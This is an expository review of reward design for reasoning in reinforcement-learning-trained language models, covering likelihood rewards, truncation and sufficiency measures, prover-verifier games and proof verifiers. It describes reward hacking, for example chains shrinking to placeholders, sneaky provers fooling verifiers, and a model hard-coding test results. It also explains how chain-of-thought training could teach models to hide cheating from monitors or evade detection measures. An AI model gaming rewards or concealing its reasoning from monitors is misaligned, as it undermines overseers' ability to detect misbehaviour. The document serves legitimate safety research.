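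They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have memorised because it appeared after the model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier maths sets, because the base model soon found valid solutions too. There was no improvement on Minerva.

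A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the chains, because there were too many for people to read. It judged each chain three times, and the researchers reported results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But they instructed the judge to treat missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a terse but sound solution could fail. If the trained model explained its steps more fully, part of the gap may reflect thoroughness rather than validity.

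Yue and colleagues made a similar measurement on a small scale by checking reasoning chains by hand. Their results suggest that base models can produce valid chains for most of the hard AIME problems they solve, but six problems are too few to be sure.

Wen, Liu and colleagues also repeated the training to see when reasoning improved. Their run reached about 44% accuracy, short of the 50% the original developers reported. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the earliest steps, for both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but many of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

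The derivation helps explain why these flaws persist. Once every response in a group has the right answer, *a* equals *b*, so answer-only training can't correct the remaining flawed chains, however many there are.

### The dispute in 2026

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an unresolved debate about whether RLVR adds new abilities. It suggests that the answer depends on how close a problem is to the limit of what the base model can do. RLVR mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but it may produce new behaviour near that limit.

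*AGPO* (2026) proposes a new training method, starting from the view that RLVR only amplifies existing solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model improves on simple sub-tasks it can already solve, then combines them into complex solutions absent from the base model.

Some of the disagreement comes from looking only at the net change in how many problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model also lost the ability to solve other problems it had solved before. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Limiting updates to the hardest group of training problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

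A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, though. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 in a row. Some of the "new" abilities may have existed before training but appeared very rarely.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It finds that most of the method's advantage comes from preserving this ability, though the evidence covers only one model family and two maths tests. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations of arithmetic errors and concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the final output distribution rather than those representations.

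Most of this work is about which problems a model can solve. A model could lose the ability to solve some problems and still reason more validly on the rest, so pass@k alone cannot show whether RLVR improves reasoning.

### Rewarding a chain by how probable it makes a good answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most essays, proofs and advice. But many of these tasks have a good reference answer. Several methods reward a chain of reasoning by how probable it makes that answer, so they need neither a checker nor a judge.

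After the policy writes a chain, the method calculates the probability the policy gives to each word of the reference answer:

*c*ᵢ = P(word *i* of the reference | question, chain, earlier words of the reference)

The methods differ in how they combine these probabilities into one reward. For a reference answer of *T* words, the main options are:

| Combination | Reward | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
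| Probability | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₜ | VeriFree |
| Log-probability | log *c*₁ + log *c*₂ + … + log *c*ₜ | JEPO, in a refined form |
| Arithmetic mean | (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ) ÷ *T* | RLPR |
| Geometric mean | (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₜ)^(1/*T*) | Native Reasoning Training |
| Weighted sum | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₜ*c*ₜ | Native Reasoning Training |

NOVER, another method of this kind, uses a geometric mean of per-word perplexities. Perplexity is the inverse of probability, so lower is better.

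Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, designed Native Reasoning Training to deal with a problem in the arithmetic mean. Most words in an answer are easy to predict, so a chain can raise the mean without helping with the few words that require reasoning. One of their remedies gives each word a weight based on its probability when there is no chain:

*w*ᵢ ∝ −log *c*ᵢ(no chain)

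Suppose a reference answer has 100 easy words with a probability of 0.9 each and one hard word with a probability of 0.1. Chain A raises only the easy words, to 0.99 each, and Chain B raises only the hard word, to 0.9. The arithmetic mean rises by 0.089 for Chain A and only 0.008 for Chain B, so it favours the chain that did no useful reasoning. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the weighted sum rises by 0.074 for Chain A and 0.143 for Chain B.

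Direct Reasoning Optimization, a 2025 method, has a similar aim. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe its reward as identifying the salient words in the reference answer and using them to guide training on open-ended tasks.

Native Reasoning Training also compares each chain with having no chain:

clipped reward = max(0, reward with chain − reward with no chain)

It then converts the clipped rewards into advantages, as GRPO does. A chain that makes the reference answer less likely gets a reward of 0, the same as an empty chain.

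Wang, Liu and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 general questions with reference answers and tested them on nine benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted version scored 76.0% on GSM8K, compared with 65.0% for RLPR and 29.0% for supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. The paper gives overall averages of 56.2, 50.8 and 46.0, but the nine listed scores average 54.5, 48.8 and 43.3, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

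RLPR's reasoning chains became short and repetitive during training on both Llama models, and a language model judge rated their quality low. The chains from Native Reasoning Training stayed long, and their quality ratings stayed the same or improved.

### When the chain disappears

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short maths answers and on long answers that no program could check. The models were Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, each with 3 billion parameters and already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The accuracy figures below are for answers built by taking the most probable word at each step.

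| Training | Accuracy on MATH, Llama / Qwen (%) | Chain length on proofs, Llama / Qwen (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 21.2 | 474 / 226 |
| RLVR | 42.7 / 55.9 | not reported |
| Probability reward | 44.2 / 56.5 | 470 / 225 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3 / 56.8 | 9 / 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no chain | 14.4 / 18.3 | 5 / 5 |

On MATH, all three rewards worked about equally well. When the researchers instead sampled answers at random from the models' probabilities, the log-probability reward did worse than RLVR, with Llama scoring 34.7% compared with 41.4%. But it did much better on perplexity, at 2.2 compared with 13.9, because it heavily penalises a model for giving the right answer a very low probability.

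The models learned almost nothing from the probability reward on proofs. If a model gives each word of a 100-word proof a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so every chain of reasoning gets a reward of practically zero. The natural logarithm of that probability is about −69, and log probabilities still differ enough between chains to be usable as rewards.

The log-probability reward improved the models' predictions of the proofs, but the models stopped reasoning. Llama's chains shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. These counts include formatting, so a 5-token chain is empty. Perplexity fell from 3.62 to 3.04 for Llama and from 3.27 to 2.77 for Qwen, exactly matching supervised fine-tuning without a chain. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, chains also shrank, to fewer than 20 tokens, and perplexity again matched supervised fine-tuning.

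Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. Before training, longer chains tended to make the reference answer less probable, which would push the policy towards shorter ones. On MATH the chains also shortened at first but later recovered. A long answer may also let the model do some of its reasoning internally as it writes, which would reduce the need for a separate chain.

Penalising short chains, or keeping the policy closer to the original model, prevented the collapse but made performance worse. First teaching the model to answer after a chain, then starting reinforcement learning, stabilised the length, but the results only matched supervised fine-tuning. JEPO did eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers with roughly ten times as much training, so chains may take longer to become useful for long answers.

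These results seem to conflict with those of Wang, Liu and colleagues. Both groups saw chains collapse with the arithmetic mean. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried the average log-probability, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean and so ranks chains in the same order. With it, their chains on proofs shrank to 9 tokens, while the geometric mean in Native Reasoning Training kept chains long.

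The clipped reward may explain this. If most chains initially make the reference answer less probable, an unclipped reward favours the shortest ones. With clipping, a long chain that makes the answer less probable and an empty chain both receive a reward of 0, so training does not favour the empty one. The two groups also used different starting models and data, and neither result isolates the effect of clipping.

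### Reasoning or hints

A chain can make a reference answer more probable by working out its content or by preparing its wording. Suppose the reference for the pens problem is "Ana gets £2 back." A chain that works out the price of four sets makes "2" more probable. One that ends "I should say how much Ana gets back" makes the other words more probable. When the reference is just "2", there is hardly any wording to prepare, so the reward is close to an ordinary check of the answer. In a long proof, much more of the text depends on choices of phrasing and order.

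The reward can also penalize good reasoning. A chain that finds a valid proof by another route may make the reference proof less probable. Similarly, suppose the reference answer argues against closing a city's main street to cars. A chain that weighs the considerations fairly and ends up supporting the closure will probably earn little reward, because on such questions the reward measures how well a chain predicts one writer's answer.

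The gains on GSM8K suggest that Native Reasoning Training does more than prepare wording, because the test problems are new and have definite answers. However, the gains are weak evidence that its chains contain better reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, RLPR achieved more than three quarters of the same gain even though its chains had become short and poor. The geometric mean hardly improved that model's predictions of the hardest words, yet it had the best average of any method on Mistral-7B.

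A more direct test would be to reword each reference answer without changing its content and score the same chains again. A chain should keep most of its advantage over an empty chain if it derives the answer's content, but lose that advantage if it only makes the original wording more likely.

Comparing with an empty chain also distinguishes Response 2 from Response 4, which no reward computed from the text alone can do. The model that wrote Response 4 already had £2 as its answer, so it might give "2" a probability of 0.99 before writing anything, and no chain could add more than 0.01. The model that wrote Response 2 might start at 0.1 and gain 0.8 from the same words. But GRPO compares only chains written by one policy for one question, and its rescaling can turn differences of less than 0.01 into full-sized advantages. The comparison measures how much the chain contributes to the answer,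 but this training does not make the policy rely more on the chain.

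## Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Even if answer-only rewards favour valid chains, as Wen, Liu and colleagues argue, a model might not use the chain it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether models trained this way use their chains and whether another reader can follow them. They then added each measurement to the reward.

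### Causal importance

Their first measure, causal importance, depends on how early the model settles on its answer. Take a chain of *T* tokens and the answer the model gave after it. Keep only the first token of the chain, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to that same answer. Then keep the first two tokens, and so on up to the full chain. If *p*ₖ is the probability after *k* tokens and *p*ₜ the probability after the whole chain:

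causal importance = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has just two outcomes, "this answer" and "any other answer". With H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), the divergence is:

JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2

It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. With base-2 logarithms it can't exceed 1, and natural logarithms would make every value about 0.69 times as large.

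Responses 2 and 4 to the pens problem make a convenient example because they have the same three sentences. The probabilities below are invented, and the cuts come after each sentence instead of each token.

| Text the model keeps | Response 2: probability of £2 | Divergence | Response 4: probability of £2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 pens is four sets." | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.004 |
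| The above and "Four sets cost £8." | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| The full chain | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Causal importance (average) | | 0.31 | | 0.002 |

Response 2's chain moves the model towards its answer, while in Response 4 the model was nearly certain of its answer from the start. Unlike the rewards based on a reference answer, causal importance uses whatever answer the model gave, so Response 1 could score as high as Response 2 even though Response 1's answer is wrong.

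### Sufficiency

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can get the same answer from the chain without seeing the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain wherever it appears word for word. They then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the chain to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. The idea comes from work on games that train models to write solutions that are easy to check.

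A causal importance near 0 means that the question alone determines the answer, while a sufficiency near 1 means that the chain alone does.

A short valid chain can fail this test. Response 2 omits the fact that Ana paid with £10, so a reader who hasn't seen the question cannot work out her change. Writing "£10 − £8" in the last sentence would fix that. The test can also be too lenient, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a capable reader can fill in missing steps.

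Read literally, the formula also gives a chain a score of 1 if the second model replies "no answer found" both times. The paper reports scores near 0 for empty chains, so either this seldom happened or the researchers didn't count it as agreement. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini produced almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.97), though OpenAI makes both models.

### Forty puzzles with an answer-only reward

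Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems whose answers a program checks. The tasks include rotating a matrix, decoding a cipher, solving small sudoku grids and finding points in a triangle. They favoured tasks on which the model had some initial success but room to improve. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples and limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens.

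Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that began with low scores rarely improved.

On small sudoku grids, the model ended up writing one fluent sentence that restated the rules and said the missing numbers would be deduced, then giving its answer without writing any deduction. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. Its whole reasoning chain became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

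To test whether such chains helped, the researchers trained more models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning models finished about 5 points behind the direct ones on average. On tasks where either measure was higher, the reasoning models finished 18 points ahead.

On tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, it reliably raised sufficiency and causal importance too. On the other tasks, sufficiency fell 63% of the time. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57), but their correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17, which could be due to chance.

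Competition maths was one of the better cases. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. But longer, more detailed chains were not always valid. One problem is to find the area of the region between the lines *y* = |*x*| and *y* = 3 − |*x*|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. In a sample from the end of training, which resembles Response 3 but is longer, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region, and calculated its area as 4.5.

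The problem was more widespread in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, where most tasks ended with low scores on both measures. In the 7-billion-parameter version, sufficiency generally improved, but some tasks still ended with causal importance near 0.

### Expert traces before reinforcement learning

If a model does as well without a chain, the task may need no reasoning, or the model may never have found reasoning that helps. To tell these cases apart, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near 0, including sudoku, matrix rotation and counting the 1s in a binary number. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if teaching a student. Before starting the usual reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2 to 512 of these explanations, leaving out the final answers.

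| Expert traces | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces, while the runs with more traces finished between roughly 50% and 63%. So reasoning was useful on these tasks, but none of the chains the model had produced on its own helped.

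Even two traces made a clear difference. That is too few to teach a task, so the traces may have worked by showing the model that a chain should contain intermediate results. After training on 64 traces, for example, the model wrote out the matrix after each operation instead of listing the operations to perform.

### Adding the measures to the reward

Expert traces require a stronger model to write them. Yu and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the two properties directly:

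reward = answer score + weight × causal importance

or the same formula with sufficiency in place of causal importance. To save computation, they cut each chain at ten places instead of at every token. A weight of 1 worked best for either measure.

Each reward raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed level with answer-only training. Three more runs with the causal importance reward, from different random starting values, gave the same result, although the answer-only model learned faster at first. The cost of calling GPT-4o-mini ruled out repeat runs with the sufficiency reward.

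Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model initially had almost no success. This is expected, since neither measure contains information about the right answer. At a weight of 1, a wrong answer with reasoning that can be followed receives the same reward as a right answer with reasoning that cannot. As with added step scores, training still favours some responses over others when every answer in a group is wrong. Accuracy stayed level, which suggests that this did little harm here.

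A model can raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, because the second model then has the question in both attempts and can solve the problem itself. To check for this, the researchers designed a stricter test that also deletes any paraphrase of the question from the chain. Models trained with the added rewards still scored higher on this test than before training, so their chains contained more than restatement. However, the test could penalize some legitimate chains, because it might delete "Ana paid £10" as a paraphrase but would probably keep "£10 − £8" as a calculation.

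### What truncation cannot tell apart

Causal importance is averaged over the length of the chain, so it depends on both whether there is a decisive step and where it comes. Suppose the model behind Response 2 added seven sentences of checking, while its probability for £2 stayed at 99%. The same two divergences would be averaged over ten sentences, and causal importance would drop from 0.31 to 0.09, so this reward discourages the model from checking its answer, even though checking is a good habit.

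A bare guess can score far higher. If nine sentences of filler leave the model's eventual answer at a probability of 0.05, and a tenth sentence states the answer and raises that probability to 0.99, the chain would score about 0.73, although it contains no reasoning.

Some of the sample chains from the causal importance run look much like this. One task asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The trained model wrote two lists of apparently random numbers, such as 992 and 210, and gave the answer 557. Nobody could predict 557 from the question, so such an answer depends heavily on the chain. In another sample, the task was to count the 1s in the binary form of 102202527. The model wrote a binary number with eight 1s, then stated that there were 16. The correct count is 17. The final answer probably depended on the sentence stating 16, but that sentence did not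 come from the working above it.

Truncation is also an imperfect test of what a model computes. A chain that stops mid-sentence is unlike the text a model normally answers from, so some of the drop in probability may come from the interruption. And a model that gives the same answer after truncation need not have fixed that answer in advance. It might be able to find the answer internally without the full chain, yet still take it from the chain when the full chain is available. Low scores therefore don't justify Yu and colleagues' inference that the model had effectively decided before it wrote anything.

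A high score also does not mean that the written reasoning describes the model's computation. In the arithmetic experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, partly scrambled traces helped a model as much as clean ones. All of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on puzzles with short reasoning chains. Longer reasoning on open-ended questions may behave differently.

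### Rewarding influence through gradients

A second way to measure dependence uses gradients instead of cutting the chain. Gradients measure how much a small change in one part of a text would alter the probability of a later part. In *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (CE-PO), Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use them to measure the influence of the prompt on the chain, of the chain on the answer, and of the prompt directly on the answer. For the direct influence, they subtract an estimate of the influence that passes through the chain.

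Raw gradients worked poorly as a reward because longer text inflated the scores, and training drove the average response length up to the limit of 2,048 tokens. To correct this, the researchers shuffled the words of the earlier text and recalculated the gradients. Any influence that remained after shuffling could not come from the text's meaning, so they removed the directions of that influence from the original gradients.

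They then convert what is left for each link into a score from 0 to 1:

link score = (largest singular value)² ÷ sum of all squared singular values

The singular values give the amount of influence along each of several independent directions. The score is 9/10 whether they are 3 and 1 or 0.03 and 0.01. The formula measures how concentrated the influence is, not how strong it is, so a chain that barely affects the answer can still score well. Causal importance would be close to 0 for such a chain.

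CE-PO combines the three link scores with an accuracy score *a*:

reward = (0.7*a*ᵖ + 0.1*s*₁ᵖ + 0.1*s*₂ᵖ + 0.1*s*₃ᵖ)^(1/*p*), with *p* = 0.2

With a small *p*, neglecting any one term sharply lowers the reward. When accuracy is 0.9 and each link is 0.5, the reward is 0.76. If one link falls to 0, the reward drops to 0.47, whereas a weighted average would drop only from 0.78 to 0.73.

Wang and colleagues trained five models on causal, legal and mathematical questions, then tested them on four other sets. The comparison model used GRPO with the accuracy score alone.

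| Model | Before training (%) | Accuracy reward (%) | CE-PO with GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking | 36.0 | 39.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 51.3 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.2 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.2 | 31.2 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.6 | 43.8 | 49.4 |

The gains are consistent, but the accuracy score was weak because it measured how closely the answer's wording matched the reference answer, so a wrong answer in similar words could earn a high reward. When the researchers instead had a language model judge answers right or wrong, Llama-3-8B scored 43.0% after training with CE-PO, slightly below where it started. The method may therefore add little when training already has a reliable check on the answer.

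The reward is also fragile. For the same model, removing any one of the three links lowered the average to between 28% and 32%, and the researchers report that the model then learned a new way to exploit length. With all three links and no accuracy term, the model still reached about 46%. The researchers did not test the trained models by truncating their chains, so the main evidence that answers came to depend more on the chains is the score that training optimised.

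### Requiring support for every step

Researchers use the word "faithful" in different senses, which causes some confusion. Many call a chain faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a chain whose statements agree with a passage the model has been given. Its method, FaithRL, is closer to scoring steps than to measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but it is meant to address the same weakness of answer-only rewards.

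When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered questions about news articles, the passage supported 67% of its answers, but the passage supported every sentence of the reasoning chain in only 6% of cases. Some sentences in the chain were unimportant, but the steps most relevant to the answer were free of unsupported claims in only 39% of cases.

An unsupported step can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues collected such cases and had GPT-5.2 write new questions aimed at the false step. The tested model then gave unsupported answers 59% of the time. This rate overstates the usual risk, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. Still, the result suggests that many of the false steps were misreadings of the passage rather than careless wording.

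In FaithRL, a checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning chain with the passage. If the final answer is wrong, every token receives a reward of −1. If it is right, sentences that the passage supports receive 1 and the others −1. The method also cuts the chain just before its first unsupported sentence and has the policy continue from there, so training can compare a bad continuation with a new one.

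The researchers expected the policy to collect rewards by writing true but useless sentences, so they subtract a penalty when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one. The penalty grows with each repetition. A policy could still write useless sentences that all differ, but it earns nothing for them unless its answer is right.

The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets. In each pair, the first figure is the percentage of answers that the passage supports, as judged by a language model. The second measures overlap with the reference answer.

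| Model | Before training | Answer-only GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

During answer-only training, the DeepSeek model's answers became better supported, but its reasoning chains became worse. FaithRL improved both. When the model answered the news questions correctly, the share of sentences in its chains that the passage did not support fell from 21% to 7.5%.

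Most of this improvement depended on the fresh continuations. Without them, 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers had support, barely more than before training, even with the sentence rewards still in place. Because the checker compares sentences only with the passage, a model could write a fully supported chain and ignore it when answering.

### The case against grading chains of thought

Some developers argue that training should not score the chain of thought at all, because they use it to watch for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. A model that plans to cheat on a programming test may write the plan down. If training penalises such passages, the model may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway, which would make its chains of thought less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

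In September 2026, OpenAI addressed this concern in its published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines do not cover deployment. They are part of a wider effort to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI called this "aspirational" at the time. In November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that, during training, it measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour.

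The company had already broken this rule by accidentally showing graders the chains during some of the training of recent models, including released ones. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, reports no clear evidence that the chains became less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. But the exposure was limited, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a reward that scores every chain throughout training.

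The rewards in this section differ in how directly they conflict with the rule.

| Reward | Does another model read the chain? | Would admitting to a shortcut lower the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal importance | No | Not in itself |
| Sufficiency | Yes | Not if the chain still leads to the answer |
| CE-PO | No | Not in itself |
| FaithRL | Yes, every sentence | Probably, if the passage doesn't support the admission |

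Causal importance complies with the rule as written, because its only inputs are the policy's own probabilities. It also avoids the most worrying incentive, which is for a model to leave admissions of misbehavior out of its reasoning. Suppose a model writes "the tests cover only two cases, so I'll return those two results" and then does so. Its program depends on that sentence, so deleting it would not raise the model's score. Sufficiency breaks the rule as written, but it doesn't reward deleting the admission either, because a reader can work out the program from it.

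The reason behind the rule still applies to both, because any reward calculated from the chain changes which chains the policy writes, whether or not a grader reads them. A model can also depend on its chain but leave what matters most out of it. Asked whether a city should close its main street to cars, it might choose considerations to suit the user's apparent opinion, never mention this, and then base its answer entirely on them. The chain's causal importance would be high despite the omission.

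Training on a measure also makes it less useful as a test. Yu and colleagues note that TRACE, a similar truncation measure, is already used to detect reward hacking in maths and programming. A model that has found a shortcut can usually answer early. If developers reward late answers, such a model can learn to delay its answer, and the measure will no longer detect the shortcut.

Training only on the answer can also produce chains that are useless for monitoring, such as one that consists of "reasoning process here". These empty chains appeared on tasks the model could do about as well without reasoning. On the tasks where accuracy rose most, answer-only training tended to make chains more informative without any added reward for dependence. Rewarding dependence therefore helps most on tasks the model can do without a chain, but chains are probably most needed for monitoring on tasks too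 hard to do without one.

Fine-tuning on expert traces fits OpenAI's rule best of the methods that Yu and colleagues tried. It raised causal importance and sufficiency without scoring any chain during reinforcement learning, so both measures remain available as independent tests. No one has shown whether a model trained this way still reports the shortcuts it takes, because the puzzles offered none.

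## Rewarding proofs that a checker accepts

How a model reached its answer matters less if the finished argument can be judged on its own. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid however its author found it, so a proof checker does not need to distinguish Response 2 to the pens problem from Response 4. In several training methods based on this idea, one model writes a complete argument, a second model or a program checks it, and the first model is rewarded if the checker accepts the argument. Unlike a process reward model, the checker judges the argument as a whole, and in newer versions it must also explain what is wrong.

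### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI developed an early version of this approach for language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems, rewarding only right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each question and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

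To keep solutions legible, meaning easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to score solutions with right answers above solutions with wrong ones. The prover then trains against that verifier in one of two roles, assigned in its prompt. The helpful role is to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky role is to write wrong ones that it accepts. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so it tends to stop accepting tricks that worked before.

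The reward that worked best compares a solution's verifier score with the average for its batch. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 1.5 points above average earns 1.5, and a wrong one with the same score earns −1.5. In the sneaky role, these signs are reversed. In either role, any solution that scores below average earns −1. A helpful prover is therefore penalized for a correct solution that the verifier scores below average, which may be one reason the method reduces accuracy.

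A second reward, which put correctness first and gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit its role, worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions developed recognisably different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier could then separate them by style without learning to spot errors. With the main reward, a tiny classifier could distinguish the two roles by the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last round.

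Training also became unstable when the verifier had a tenth of the usual compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read.

### What legibility costs

In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments. By the final round, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, although the prover solved many more problems. But the game improved the prover's accuracy only half as much as training on answers alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the game and 80% for training on answers alone.

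The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

In this game, a solution counts as correct whenever its final answer is right. Response 3 would therefore count as correct, and the verifier would learn to score it above Response 1. The contractors were told to judge the solution rather than the answer, but if Kirchner and colleagues scored them against the same labels, a contractor who rejected Response 3 for its meaningless subtraction would have been marked wrong. The game makes wrong answers easier to detect, which is a narrower goal than making every step valid.

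Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to get right answers. The other, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it must keep the solver's answer. On new school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained for both goals scored 22.3%. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the translator worked from a full solution, while the single model had to write its proof without any prior reasoning, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They did not test the translations on people.

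The translator already has an answer when it starts to write, so its text is a justification after the fact, as in Response 4. This does no harm if the aim is to check the answer, but the translation reveals little about how the solver worked. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the solver from the translator, partly because they feared that training the chain of thought directly could teach a model to hide its intentions.

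### Training a verifier to find real faults

These games need a known final answer, and many proof problems don't have one. In a proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, only the argument can be checked. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a system for such problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They started from the observation that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then claimed the proofs were sound.

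They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly refine candidate proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives a score on the same scale. At first its reward was:

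verifier reward = format × (1 − |its score − experts' score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains both an analysis and a score, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the faults in the analysis are real, so a verifier could learn that a certain kind of proof usually scores 0, give it 0 and report a fault that isn't there.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses for whether the claimed faults existed and justified the score. A further model learned to predict those ratings, and its rating became a third term in the product:

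verifier reward = format × (1 − |its score − experts' score|) × rating of the analysis

Response 3 to the pens problem would deserve 0 as a proof. The table gives the reward for four possible analyses of the response, assuming the second check works as intended.

| Verifier's analysis of Response 3 | Score term | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0: "subtracts pounds from pens" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
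| Score 0: "12 − 10 is not 2" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 0: both of these claims | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 1: "no faults" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

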